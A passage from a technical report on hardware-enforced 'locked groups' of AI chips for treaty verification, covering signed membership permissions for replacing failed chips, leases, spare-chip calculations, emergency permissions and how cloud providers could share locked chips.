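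Each of the 63 surviving chips and chip 903 would send a random number with the owner's request. At 128 bits each, these numbers add about one kilobyte to the permission. Petrie calculates that a new number of this length has only about a 1 in 10^25 chance of matching one from any of 36 trillion earlier licences. Version numbers already stop most attempts to reuse an old permission, but chip 903 has no earlier version of group 40 to compare with, so it depends on its random number. The random number can also partly replace the expiry date if a chip has no reliable clock. The chip can discard the number when it loses power or has run for a set time, and the permission then no longer works on that chip.

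The size limit could be set in the permission, in the chip's circuits, or in both. A limit in the circuits is safer, because even someone who stole the issuer's key could not raise it. But the parties to a treaty may want to change the limit later. Manufacturers could build in a maximum and let permissions set a lower limit.

The number of signatures depends on who the issuer is, which a later section covers.

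### Replacing chip 17 with chip 903

When the permission arrives, each survivor first checks the signature with the issuer's public key. Petrie recommends building this key into the circuits during manufacture, which makes it much harder to alter. The survivor then confirms that:

- the group number and old version match its own records;
- its own random number is in the permission, which has not expired;
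- chip 17 is on its list and chip 903 is not;
- the new list matches the fingerprint and has no more than 64 names.

If any check fails, the survivor keeps its old list. Chip 903 makes similar checks and also refuses the permission if it still belongs to another group.

The survivors must then check that the new part is chip 903 and that its firmware is sound. They can do this with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard that lets the components of a computer identify each other. DMTF, an industry association that develops standards for managing computer systems, published version 1.4 in its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). SPDM became an international standard in February 2026, when ISO/IEC published its *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026), which covers mutual authentication, firmware measurement and secure sessions.

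The source code of QEMU, an open-source program that emulates computer hardware, defines the protocol's main messages, which fit this case well. A survivor, say chip 5, requests a fingerprint of chip 903's certificates, and the certificates themselves if chip 5 does not already have them. A certificate is a statement, here signed by the manufacturer, that a public key belongs to a particular chip. Chip 5 then tests chip 903's identity with a random 32-byte number and requests an attestation of its firmware. For a locked group, the attestation would also have to state that chip 903 belongs to no other group.

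SPDM is already in use on AI chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how Nvidia's driver on the host computer opens an SPDM session with the GPU's built-in control processor. The two establish a shared secret, from which they derive all the keys that protect data travelling between them. O'Gara and colleagues had expected a locked group to need encryption on the fast links between chips as well, and Nvidia has added this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Blackwell GPUs can encrypt their NVLink traffic, with a performance overhead that grows with the amount of data they exchange. These features protect a customer's data from others. Because the host's driver starts each session, these features do not by themselves give an outside body any control over which GPUs work together.

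Once the checks succeed, the chips stop sending data under the old keys, record version 12, delete the old keys and agree on new ones. They could agree on new keys without relying on any single chip by adapting an older accelerator design. In *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022), every party to a job supplies a random number, and a security unit on the chip combines the numbers to derive certain keys. These keys are fresh as long as at least one party is honest. If all 64 chips contributed in this way, one chip with a faulty random number generator could not make the group's new secret predictable.

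Each chip must also store the new version in a form that survives a power cut and that the owner cannot reset. Antifuses, tiny elements on a chip that a high voltage changes permanently, could do this. Petrie proposes them for counting licences and estimates that 2,000 would be enough for daily licences over five years. Membership changes would need far fewer. At 9 replacements a year for every 100 chips, a 64-chip group would change about once every nine weeks, or 29 times in five years. Petrie warns that an attacker might disable the external source of the high voltage, so a chip should confirm that it has written the new version before using the new list.

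The owner might deliver the permission to only some of the survivors, by accident or on purpose. Suppose 40 receive it and 23 do not. The 40 form a group of 41 with chip 903. The other 23 stay at version 11, and if chip 17 actually works, they can still run with it as a group of 24. The owner would then have 65 working chips instead of 64, but neither group would exceed the limit, and the two groups could not exchange data because their keys differ. An honest operator who lost some messages could resend the permission before it expired.

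### Three rules that keep a group closed

The example depends on three rules holding through every change: a chip belongs to only one group at a time, a group never exceeds its member limit, and membership version numbers only increase.

If a chip could belong to two groups, it could pass averaged gradients from one to the other. Two groups of 64 chips that shared one chip could then work as a cluster of 127. If a group could return to an earlier version of its membership, the owner could run it with chip 903 for an hour, then go back to version 11 and run it with chip 17 for the next hour.

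With all three rules in force and no chip's lock broken, a locked group cannot grow into an oversized cluster through its fast links. Each chip exchanges data at high speed only with chips that are on its list and that prove they have the same group number, version and fingerprint. All chips joined by fast links, whether directly or through other chips, therefore hold the same list. Since that list has at most 64 names, the cluster has at most 64 chips, even if the owner connects them in a ring or a long chain. This limit does not cover the slow links between groups.

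The fingerprint is needed to stop the owner from using replacements to enlarge the cluster. Suppose chip 903 arrives faulty and the owner asks for chip 904 before the survivors have applied the first change. If the issuer signs a second permission from version 11 to version 12, two different lists exist with the same version number. The owner could give one permission to half the survivors and the other to the rest. All 63 survivors are on both lists, so without a fingerprint they would continue to work together, and both newcomers could join them. The cluster would then have 65 chips, and each further permission of this kind would add another.

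With a fingerprint, the two halves would refuse to work with each other. This would protect the limit but also split an honest owner's group. Barnes and colleagues require every MLS application either to prevent such conflicts or to decide which commit counts. For a locked group, the simplest rule is that the issuer never signs two different changes from the same version. The issuer would replace chip 903 with chip 904 in a separate change, from version 12 to version 13.

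### How to retire a chip that may not be dead

These steps control only what the remaining chips do. Chip 17 still has its device identity key, its old list and its old session keys. A failed chip cannot confirm its own failure, so the issuer cannot distinguish it from a working chip that the owner has unplugged. A later section covers false claims of failure, but even honest owners need a procedure that ends a removed chip's membership.

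If chip 17 still works well enough to answer, it could help with its own removal by deleting its keys and signing a statement that it has left the group. In MLS, a member can ask to leave but cannot complete the removal alone. Whoever commits a change knows the new secret, so another member has to commit the removal, according to an expired draft from the IETF, the body that publishes the MLS standard. A signed departure could work for chips that move to a new owner and for some failing chips, but not for chips that die suddenly. The B200 that Lablup replaced deteriorated for weeks before it dropped out, which might have left time for a signed departure.

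As soon as the survivors change their keys, chip 17 can no longer read their traffic or take part in their work, even if it stays silent. However, it may still be able to work with other chips that remain at version 11. If a technician replaces a whole tray of four chips, the four removed chips all hold the same old list and could continue as a small group. Any survivors could do the same if the owner withheld the permission from them.

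A lease would stop these leftover groups. Each membership would lapse on a set date unless the issuer renewed it, and each renewal would name the group's current version. Chips still at version 11 could not use a renewal that named version 12, so their fast links would shut down when the old lease ended. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar method for enforcing firmware updates, in which a chip needs a periodic licence that states the lowest acceptable firmware version.

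A lease works even when no message can reach the removed chip. Petrie designed the security blocks to stop without a fresh licence because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded location. MLS is less strict with silent members. Barnes and colleagues recommend that members renew their keys regularly, usually every few hours or days, and that the group eventually remove those that do not. Removal protects the group but does not affect the silent device.

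A lapsed lease could disable only part of a chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions a version of licensing in which chips lose only some functions if an expected confirmation does not arrive. Petrie suggests that some security blocks could control the circuits that pass messages. A chip with a lapsed membership could then lose its fast links but still compute alone. But these ideas are far from ready. Ansari lists hardware off-switches, which rely on similar circuits, among the mechanisms treaty verification needs most that are still in research and development.

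The length of the lease determines how long a removed chip could remain useful to its owner. With 250 replacements a day among one million locked chips and a seven-day lease, at most 1,750 removed chips, or about 0.2 percent, would still have a valid membership at any time. A 90-day lease would raise that to 22,500, or more than 2 percent. Since most of those chips would really be broken, a week seems acceptable. Petrie also recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a lost connection to the authoriser.

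Short leases require many more signatures. One million chips in groups of 64 make 15,625 groups, so renewing every lease daily would take about 60 times as many signatures as the replacements do. Computers could easily handle this, because a renewal doesn't change a group's membership and needs no investigation. The bigger drawback is that every locked group would depend on regular contact with the issuer, and a long interruption would stop them all.

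A lease also needs a reliable way to measure time. Petrie and Aarne mention a secure clock or a counter of the chip's operating cycles, and note that an owner could get around the counter by leaving a chip unused to save its allowance for later. Chip 17, for example, could go into storage with five days left on its lease and run for those five days a year later. Petrie's design prevents this by resetting the allowance to zero whenever the chip loses power, but every ordinary reboot would then require a new licence.

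The issuer could instead require the owner to return or destroy the failed chip. But a dead chip cannot sign anything to prove its identity, so an owner could put chip 17's label on another dead chip and keep the real one running. Inspectors would need a way to read the chip's identity from the silicon, or a mark on the package that nobody could move or copy. No published design for locked groups seems to include either. The group would also run one chip short for days or weeks if it had to wait for shipping and inspection.

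It therefore makes more sense to admit chip 903 as soon as the remaining chips have excluded chip 17, let the old lease run out, and collect the failed chip afterwards. Collection would still matter if the owner had broken the lock on a chip and then reported it as failed. New keys would protect the group from that chip, but a lease works only if the chip's own circuits enforce it. The chip could still work with any other unlocked hardware, and only taking it away would stop it.

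## How fast must a permission arrive, and how much time can spares buy?

A permission can usually take days to arrive without doing much harm, as long as the group has a few spares. A spare is a chip that the issuer has admitted in advance and sits idle until another member fails. The other chips already have it on their lists, so the operator can bring it into a job within minutes and request a permission later to refill the empty place. At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, a group of 1,024 chips needs about seven spares to absorb a one-week wait. Without spares, a job that needs every chip would be stopped almost two-thirds of the time.

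### What happens when a chip fails

After a failure, the operator's software has to detect the fault, find the faulty machine, bring in a replacement and reconnect the chips. It then loads the last checkpoint, a copy of the model and the state of its training, and repeats the work done since that copy was saved.

At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues found that a failure with a clear error message took about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to locate. Jobs that hang without a clear error message are harder to diagnose, and one took more than an hour and a half by hand. The remaining steps often took more than 10 minutes for jobs on 10,000 GPUs.

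Salpekar and colleagues timed these steps at Meta on up to 98,000 GPUs. Finding a replacement took up to five minutes if the job returned all its chips to the company's shared pool and asked for a new set, and much less if standby chips were ready. Reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. Altogether, recovery at the largest scale took up to 10 minutes.

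Repeating lost work can take longer than the rest of a recovery. *PHOENIX* (2026) describes a system that swaps in a replacement without restarting the whole job. In a test that combined recovery times measured on 64 servers with randomly generated failures, the system recovered from each failure in about 30 seconds. An ordinary restart took 150 seconds, plus the time to repeat the lost work. One failure came 2,366 steps after the last checkpoint, which is about 82 minutes of training.

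*FFTrainer* (2025) gives formulas for the share of time lost to failures. Let F be the average time between failures, R the recovery time and C the time between checkpoints. Recovery takes R/(F + R) of the time, and repeated work takes (C/2)/(F + R), because failures come, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. Meta's Llama 3 run had a failure every three hours. At that rate, with a 10-minute recovery and a checkpoint every 30 minutes, recovery takes about 5 percent of the time and repeated work about 8 percent.

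A slow permission makes R much longer, but only for failures that require a new chip. If 9 percent of chips fail this way each year, a 1,024-chip group has such a failure about every four days. If the group has no spares and its job needs every chip, it loses 1 percent of its time when each permission takes an hour, 20 percent when it takes a day, and 64 percent when it takes a week.

### Which jobs can continue with fewer chips

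Many large jobs no longer stop completely when a chip fails. The operator drops the replica, or copy of the model, that contains the chip and lets the others continue. Salpekar and colleagues tested this with 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each. Losing and later restoring one replica stalled the whole job for about 3 minutes instead of 10. They calculate that this raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 percent if a failure occurs every 18 minutes, as they estimate. Their measured rate implies a failure every 50 minutes, which would make the shares about 80 and 93 percent.

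Google uses a similar method. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its system loses tens of seconds per interruption, instead of the 10 minutes or more it would lose waiting for healthy machines. It then runs at about 97 percent of normal speed until the missing chips return.

These results come from clusters far larger than a locked group would be. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size of a replica at 128 to about 2,000 GPUs. A group of 1,024 chips with 128-chip replicas would lose an eighth of its capacity by dropping one. If a single replica filled the group, dropping it would stop all the group's work.

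Continuing with an incomplete replica is harder. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the calculations for each layer of the model and must exchange results, so one missing chip can stop them all. Arfeen and colleagues estimate that with groups of 64 chips, failures in 0.1 percent of the GPUs in a 32,000-GPU cluster cut its usable capacity to 94 percent. They propose spreading each layer over the remaining chips, such as 62 of the 64, and giving that replica less data. In their simulations, this reduced training speed by only 3 percent, even with many failed chips.

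Another method is to give a failed chip's work to other chips during their idle moments, as the system ReCycle does. *ElasWave* (2025), a later paper, warns that large jobs leave too few idle moments and that some chips run out of memory. Operators can also rearrange a job completely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a training system that its team resized across five layouts without losing the training state.

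Researchers disagree about whether dropping a replica harms the model. Arfeen and colleagues object that it changes the amount of data processed per step, which they consider incompatible with the standard training method. Salpekar and colleagues removed up to three replicas at once in experiments on 256 GPUs and found only temporary fluctuations, with no clear difference in the final model. They concede that small experiments may not predict results at full scale.

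When a chip in a locked group dies, it can stay on the list while the others work without it. The operator therefore needs the issuer's permission only to restore the group to its full size.

### What a delay costs

The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the retail price of one chip in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack at $4.00 an hour, and the cost of owning one at $1.86 an hour for the largest cloud companies. Prices vary widely. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports a median of $5.45 an hour for the newest chips in November 2026. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the older H100 at $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. The table uses $4 an hour to calculate the cost of waiting for one permission.

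| Wait | All 1,024 chips stop | One 128-chip replica stops | Only the failed chip is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $11 | $1 | 1 cent |
| 1 hour | $4,100 | $510 | $4 |
| 1 day | $98,000 | $12,300 | $96 |
| 1 week | $688,000 | $86,000 | $670 |

A 1,024-chip group rents for about $36 million a year at this price. If it stopped for a day after every failure, it would lose a fifth of that, about $7 million. A group that could run with one chip fewer would lose very little from the same delay.

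### How many spares replace a fast signature

Suppose chips fail independently and each replacement takes T days. The number of missing chips at any moment then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. Its mean, m, is the number of failures per day times T, and the probability of exactly k missing chips is m^k × e^(−m) / k!. Replacement times may vary, as long as they average T and don't depend on each other.

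At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, 1,024 chips have 0.25 failures a day, so with a one-week wait an average of 1.77 chips are missing. Six or fewer are missing 99.77 percent of the time, and seven or fewer 99.95 percent, so the group needs seven spares to stay at full strength 99.9 percent of the time. The table applies the same target to other waits.

| Wait for each replacement | Average missing from 1,024 chips | Spares for 1,024 chips | Spares for 64 chips |
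|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 day | 0.25 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 week | 1.8 | 7 | 2 |
| 30 days | 7.6 | 17 | 4 |

Three spares cost about $105,000 a year at the rental price, far less than the $7 million that a job would lose by stopping for a day after each failure. A month's wait is 30 times as long as a day's but requires less than six times as many spares. At the lower failure rate of 3.3 percent a year, four spares would cover a week's wait and nine would cover a month's.

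Small groups need proportionally more spares, because a spare that belongs to one locked group can't help another. To cover a one-week wait, 16 groups of 64 chips need 32 spares in total, while a single group of 1,024 needs seven.

The wait in the table includes both the physical repair and the permission. Arfeen and colleagues assume that replacing hardware takes three to five days and suggest that even this may be optimistic. Today's operators avoid most of that delay by taking another machine from a shared pool. A locked group can't do this, and its owner may have to wait for the repair and then for the permission. A technician should install the new chip before the owner requests permission, because the chip may lose its random number when its power is cut.

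Waiting a day for the issuer's review adds little to the number of spares a group needs. If installation takes four days, a 1,024-chip group needs five spares, and the extra day raises this to six. Signing instantly instead of within a day therefore saves the group one spare, worth about $35,000 a year. A 64-chip group needs two spares either way.

An operator could also move the whole job to another complete group, which requires no permission. *MoFa* (2025) lists a similar step, rescheduling every machine in a job, as the most drastic of three levels of recovery. But with a one-week wait for permission and no spares, 83 percent of 1,024-chip groups would be missing at least one chip at any given time, so an owner would have few complete groups to move to.

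### When failures come together

ByteDance already uses a calculation of this kind. Wan and colleagues estimate how many machines could fail at once and keep enough standbys to cover 99 percent of cases. For a job on 1,024 machines with 16 GPUs each, that means four standbys. They justify this by noting that failures in large jobs are usually independent and that several machines rarely fail together.

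When that assumption is wrong, a group needs many more spares. Suppose the same number of chips fail, but always in sets of four because they share a tray. A 1,024-chip group with a one-week wait then needs 16 spares instead of seven. If single chips fail but technicians remove the whole tray each time, the group needs 28.

*Morphlux* (2025), a proposal for connecting chips with optical circuits, finds a similar effect. In its calculation for 64 chips, four spare chips are enough to meet a 95 percent availability target when chips fail individually, but meeting it generally takes two spare servers, or eight chips, when whole four-chip servers fail.

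Failure rates also change over time. In the larger Meta cluster that Kokolis and colleagues studied, the worst rate was about 2.7 times the average. If the chip failure rate rose that much in a locked group with seven spares and a one-week wait, the group would run short about 11 percent of the time instead of 0.05 percent. If a manufacturing defect destroyed 2 percent of its chips at once, the group would lose 20, more than the 17 spares allotted for a one-month wait. Keeping enough spares for every such event would be wasteful, so the issuer also needs a way to respond quickly in an emergency.

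### Where the spares fit

If spares count toward the size limit, a group with a limit of 1,024 and seven spares has 1,017 working chips and loses less than 1 percent of its capacity. A 64-chip group with two spares loses 3 percent.

Leaving spares out of the count would be safe only if the chips themselves kept the spares idle. Members could withhold their session keys from a spare until another member had permanently left the group, and record the replacement so that the owner could not reverse it. Nobody seems to have published such a design. For larger groups, it is probably simpler to count the spares and accept the small loss. The owner could also use them for less urgent work.

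The network's layout also affects how easily a system can include spares. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne discuss spares for sealed enclosures that nobody can open for repairs. They expect extra chips to be simpler to include in hub-and-spoke systems such as the NVL72, where every chip connects to central switches. In a grid such as Google's TPU network, chips pass data through their neighbours, so one dead chip disrupts the routes of others.

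A 72-chip rack suits this approach well if the whole rack is one locked group. An operator could run a job on 64 chips in 16 trays and keep the other two trays as spares. Even if every fault disabled a whole tray, the spares would cover a one-week wait more than 99.9 percent of the time.

Google has reduced the problem in its grids by replacing chips in larger blocks. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google builds its grids from 64-chip racks called cubes. Switches with tiny movable mirrors connect the cubes by light and can route around a faulty one. A full system of Ironwood, Google's 2025 chip, has 144 cubes. It can run four jobs of about 2,000 chips each on 128 cubes and keep the other 16 as spares. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google also reserved a few cubes per system for failures and maintenance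 when it trained Gemini Ultra.

This works for a locked group only if the group includes all the cubes. A group of 9,216 chips may be larger than a treaty would allow. If the limit were one cube, a dead chip would leave a hole in the grid that the optical switches between cubes could not fill.

### Seconds, hours or days

An issuer could offer different levels of service. Its computers could sign requests automatically within seconds, after checking that the new chip is genuine and belongs to no other group, and that the request names the current membership version. The computers could not check whether the old chip is dead.

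A staffed review would take hours. Employees could read error logs and repair records, compare the request with the owner's earlier ones and ask questions. If each review took 15 minutes of an employee's time, the 250 requests a day expected from one million locked chips would occupy about eight full-time employees. Covering nights and weekends would require more, but the staff would still cost little compared with the chips.

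An inspection would take days, but an inspector could examine the failed chip and take it away. Sending an inspector after each of 250 failures a day would be impractical. Monthly visits would be much easier, requiring only 20 trips a month for one million chips in 20 halls of 50,000 each. But if every replacement had to wait up to 30 days for the next visit, a 1,024-chip group would need about 17 spares, even if a technician installed the new chips beforehand.

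For routine failures, a staffed review within a day seems the best choice, because a large group would need only one more spare than it would with instant signing. Inspectors could collect the failed chips on their next visit without delaying the replacements. Automatic signing would then be most useful for emergencies.

### Emergency permissions

An emergency begins when a group runs out of spares and its job can't continue with fewer chips. The issuer could respond with a provisional permission, signed automatically and valid for perhaps three days. Staff would review the case in that time and, if they approved it, extend the new chip's membership. If they refused, the membership would lapse and the group would be short of a chip again.

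The issuer would have to limit the number of provisional permissions, and could use the spares calculation as a starting point. A 1,024-chip group would have more than 17 failures in only about one 30-day period in a thousand, so an automatic limit of 17 a month would rarely affect an honest owner with ordinary failures. A defective batch of chips or an overheated hall could cause more failures than that, but a member of staff should look at those cases anyway.

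Signing permissions before a failure would be riskier than admitting more spares, and no faster for the operator. The issuer can't know which chip will fail, so it would have to let the new chip replace any member. The owner could also keep these permissions and use them whenever convenient.

### When the issuer is unreachable

If only the owner's network is down, the request and the permission can be carried on a storage drive, because the signature is valid however the message arrives. An outage at the issuer is more serious, although sharing the work among several signers could make such an outage less likely.

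During an outage, a group should at first continue with its current members and use its spares. If replacements normally take five days, having ten spares instead of six would keep a 1,024-chip group running through an outage that adds a week to that wait. Groups with fewer spares would have to shrink, and a job that could not run on fewer chips would stop.

Leases set a firmer deadline, because even a fully working group loses its fast links when its lease runs out. The timing of renewals therefore matters as much as the length of the lease. If groups renewed seven-day leases only on the last day, a one-day outage would stop about a seventh of them. If they renewed every day, each would have at least six days left when the outage began. Chips should warn the operator well before the deadline so that the job can save a checkpoint.

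A lease of a week or two, renewed daily, would give the issuer time to recover from an outage without letting an owner escape its control for long. If all groups stopped as soon as they lost contact, anyone who could disrupt the issuer could idle them, and one million idle chips would cost $96 million a day at $4 an hour each. Groups shouldn't be able to run indefinitely without contact either, because a chip can't distinguish an outage from an owner who has unplugged the cable.

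## Can locked groups serve a cloud that keeps reassigning chips?

Failures change the membership of a 1,024-chip group about every four days, but a cloud provider may give the same chips to several customers in one day. If each new job needed its own locked group, the issuer would have to sign thousands of permissions a day, perhaps hundreds of thousands, for one million chips. Few customers would accept waiting a day for review before each job.

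The simplest solution is to lock the largest group that the treaty allows and let the provider divide it among customers without asking anyone for approval. This keeps the lock strong, but it wastes capacity when many jobs need slightly more than half a group. Most of that waste would disappear if chips could safely form smaller groups within a larger approved pool, but nobody appears to have built chips that can do this.

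### How a cloud allocates chips

A cloud's scheduler is the program that decides which job runs on which chips. Customers request a number of chips and wait in a queue until the scheduler finds a suitable set. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi et al., 2025) describes how Google does this for jobs that use anything from one TPU to several whole TPU supercomputers. A job can start only when all its chips are available. Because other jobs constantly start and finish, the free chips are often in the wrong places, and the scheduler may have to make room by interrupting a running job, which is called preemption.

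Google's scheduler tends to preempt medium-sized jobs, because the largest take too long to restart and the smallest usually finish soon or fit easily somewhere else. Google also leaves some machines underused so that urgent jobs can start quickly.

*GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines an Alibaba cluster of 10,365 GPUs in October 2024. Customers can run "spot" jobs, which clouds typically discount by 60 to 90 percent because the jobs may be interrupted at any time, often with about 30 seconds' notice. The cluster evicted about half of its spot jobs on average, with rates ranging from 2 percent in quiet hours to 94 percent in the late morning. Ninety percent of jobs finished within 6.4 hours, but 1 percent ran for more than 19.8 days.

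Chips also change jobs when the operator suspects a fault. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah et al., 2024) describes how Google's scheduler, Borg, signals the affected job to save a checkpoint, restarts it on other machines and sends the suspect hardware for repair. Some jobs also change size while they run.

Most jobs are small. In one cluster *OmniPilot* (2026) examined, jobs on a single H100 or A100 made up 81 percent of demand. Duan and colleagues found larger requests at Alibaba, where 70 percent were for a full server of eight GPUs. However, *COMPASS-ABS* (Zhou and Wu, 2026) puts that share at only 30 percent in a trace it calls GFS, so the released data may cover a different mix of work.

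The few large jobs can still occupy most of the chips. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) lists the sizes of the slices (sets of chips assigned to one job) that Google used on one day in November 2022. The table's last column estimates each size's share of the chips, assuming that the published percentages count slices and that all slices ran for the same length of time.

| Chips in the slice | Share of slices | Estimated share of chips |
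|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 64 | 29% | 1% |
| 64 | 14% | 2% |
| 128–192 | 18% | 6% |
| 256–384 | 12% | 8% |
| 512–768 | 13% | 17% |
| 1,024–1,536 | 4% | 11% |
| 2,048–3,072 | 8% | 55% |

### How much capacity a rigid lock strands

Suppose a provider has two locked groups of 1,024 chips and two customers who each need 600. Each job takes one group and leaves 424 of its chips, or 41 percent, unused. The 848 leftover chips could run a third job of 800 if the groups weren't locked, but the lock limits them to jobs of 424 chips or fewer. A job of 1,100 chips could not run at all, even if the treaty allowed groups of 2,048, because these groups are already locked at 1,024.

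The same problem already exists on a smaller scale inside servers. Zhou and Wu give the example of three servers with 3, 5 and 2 free GPUs. A job that needs two sets of four GPUs, each within one server, cannot start, although ten GPUs are free.

Zhou and Wu's remedy relies on most jobs using 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs per server. These numbers divide evenly into eight, and single-GPU jobs can fill the remaining gaps. They prove that, for a suitable mix of jobs, their scheduler leaves at most two more servers partly filled than the unavoidable minimum. To do this, it sometimes moves running jobs. A provider could also move jobs between locked groups without any permission, because every chip would stay in its group.

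Spares complicate this arithmetic. If seven chips in a group of 1,024 are kept as spares, the remaining 1,017 have room for only one job of 512, and 505 sit idle. The treaty limit should therefore be slightly above a power of two. A limit of 1,088 chips, or 17 of Google's 64-chip cubes, would leave room for two jobs of 512 and 64 spares. In their 2026 paper, Jouppi and colleagues give a similar reason for Ironwood's 9,216 chips.

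Small jobs can fill some of the gaps, but there may not be enough of them. In Google's sample, almost three-quarters of slices had 384 chips or fewer, but these slices held only about 17 percent of the chips, so they could not fill gaps that covered 41 percent of a cluster.

Some of this capacity would be idle even without locks, because clouds don't allocate every chip today. Alibaba allocated 74 percent of the A100s and 68 percent of the H800s to customers on average, according to Duan and colleagues. They blame much of the shortfall on poor scheduling, which a lock would make harder to fix.

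### Two systems that already regroup chips

Nvidia and Google both reconfigure groups of chips quickly under central control. In Nvidia's GB200 racks, the operator can use software to divide the GPUs on the fast NVLink network into partitions. Nvidia says GPUs in different partitions have no communication path between them, presumably meaning no NVLink path. By default, all the GPUs share one partition, according to Nvidia's *High-Speed Fabric Management*.

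Nvidia's *NVLink Partitioning* describes how customers can create partitions and change which GPUs are in each one. The customer's request goes into a database. A monitoring program then compares the database with the actual partitions and sends the switches' controller commands to add or remove GPUs until the two match. The program normally runs once a minute. In a test with 556 simulated racks, or about 40,000 GPUs, one pass took 27 to 33 seconds.

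An NVLink partition can't extend beyond one 72-GPU rack, or two 36-GPU racks cabled together. But it doesn't limit the size of a training cluster, because the racks also connect to each other through a separate network, InfiniBand. A treaty lock would have to cover that network too.

Google regroups its TPUs by turning the mirrors in its optical switches, which can join any free cubes in the system. In Google's earlier, fixed systems, Borg had to find a block of neighbouring free chips, and sometimes had to move smaller jobs to create one. Zu and colleagues describe what happens now when a customer requests a large slice:

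1. Borg selects a set of free cubes and publishes a request to connect them.
2. A second program, the Pod Manager, picks up the request and turns the mirrors.
3. Once the connections work, Borg sends the job to the chosen machines.
4. Each machine runs a health check, and if one fails, Borg selects different cubes.
5. The software sets up routes between the chips, and the job starts.

The mirrors move in milliseconds, although reconfiguring a slice takes about ten seconds, according to *Gemini*. Each job has exclusive use of its links, and Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues compare the separation between slices to an air gap. But this separation doesn't limit training. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several 8,960-chip systems in more than one data centre.

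Both systems trust the operator, which a treaty lock cannot do, because the operator may want an oversized cluster. In Nvidia's system, an administrator can put every GPU in a rack into the same partition. The monitoring program checks for changes made directly at the switches, by default every ten minutes, but it runs on the operator's own computers. Google's chips likewise accept any instructions from Borg and the Pod Manager. O'Gara and colleagues write that management software may be the easiest way to monitor a friendly operator's cluster, but doubt that a regulator could rely on it without leaving cheap ways to tamper with it.

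Even so, these systems show that physical regrouping isn't the bottleneck. If the chips themselves required a signature, an issuer that answered within a few seconds would add little to the time a large job already takes to start.

### Four ways to share locked chips

An issuer could give a cloud more freedom in four ways. The table compares them for one million chips, with a limit of 1,024 chips per group and 250 replacements a day, the highest rate estimated earlier. The last column assumes every job needs 600 chips.

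| Method | Permissions needed | What the issuer learns | Idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock each group of 1,024 once | Up to 250 a day, for repairs | Which chips form each group, and when the owner replaces them | 41% |
| Sign a new membership for every job | Perhaps 2,500 to 500,000 a day | The size, time and place of every job | Almost none in a large cluster |
| Let chips enforce an adjustable cap | None, unless the cap changes | Nothing about jobs | Almost none in a large cluster |
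| Approve pools of 8,192 in advance | Up to 250 a day, for repairs | Which chips form each pool, and when the owner replaces them | 5% |

Locking each group once takes 977 permissions at the start. After that, the issuer handles only repairs and moves, and the provider can start, stop and resize jobs inside a group as it likes without weakening the size limit. Schedulers can already work within such boundaries. Nvidia describes a setting in Slurm, a widely used scheduler, that treats each NVLink partition as a block and by default keeps a job within one block.

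The treaty lock would not protect customers in the same group from each other, because all members of the group hold the keys to each other's traffic. The provider would need a second layer of separation, which it could control itself. Nvidia's partitions would work. The provider could also separate customers through the service that lets GB200 GPUs in different servers share memory. Nvidia's *Slurm Workload Management* recommends running this service separately for each job so that one customer can't read another's memory.

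### A signature for every job

If the issuer signed a new membership for every job, the provider could combine any free chips up to the limit. The number of permissions the issuer would have to sign depends on the size and length of the jobs. Google's sample implies an average slice of about 390 chips. If each slice ran for a day, one million busy chips would need about 2,500 permissions a day. If the average job instead used eight chips for six hours, the same chips would need 500,000 a day. For comparison, *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) counted 7,399 jobs in ten days from only 150 users of an academic cluster.

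A computer could easily sign 500,000 permissions a day, or about six per second, but people could not review that many. Reviewing even 2,500 a day, at 15 minutes each, would take about 80 full-time employees, compared with eight for repairs.

Customers already wait in queues, with a median wait of 4.8 hours for an eight-GPU job at Alibaba, but the issuer couldn't use that time for a review. The scheduler can't determine which chips will become free until the end of the wait, so it could name them in a request only moments before the job should start. An issuer outage would therefore block new jobs almost immediately, long before any lease ran out.

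The issuer also couldn't time each permission to expire when its job ends. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that, on a cluster for developing language models, jobs that users cancelled took up most of the GPU time, partly because developers often can't tell in advance how many training steps they need. When a job ended early, the provider would have to request another change to free the job's chips.

Frequent changes could also use up a chip's antifuses. Petrie's estimate of 2,000 antifuses was enough for one licence a day over five years. If a chip used one antifuse to record each membership change and changed groups four times a day, it would run out in 500 days.

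The issuer could avoid many of these signatures by permanently locking small blocks, such as Google's 64-chip cubes, and signing permissions only to join blocks together. In Google's sample, 43 percent of slices would have fitted inside one cube and needed no signature.

### What allocation records reveal

A permission for every job would give the issuer a detailed record of the cloud's business. Even without customer names, the record would show each job's size, start and end, and anyone who knew a customer's habits might recognise that customer. Duan and colleagues could distinguish four organisations by their GPU use. One used between 74 and 86 GPUs at a time and another between 67 and 90, while a third used 35.7 percent fewer at weekends. Duan and colleagues use such patterns to predict demand, but a rival could use them to guess when a company had started a large project. *Plenty of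 Room in the Middle* similarly breaks down the use of an academic cluster by department, showing that chemists reserved 38.2 percent of the GPU time.

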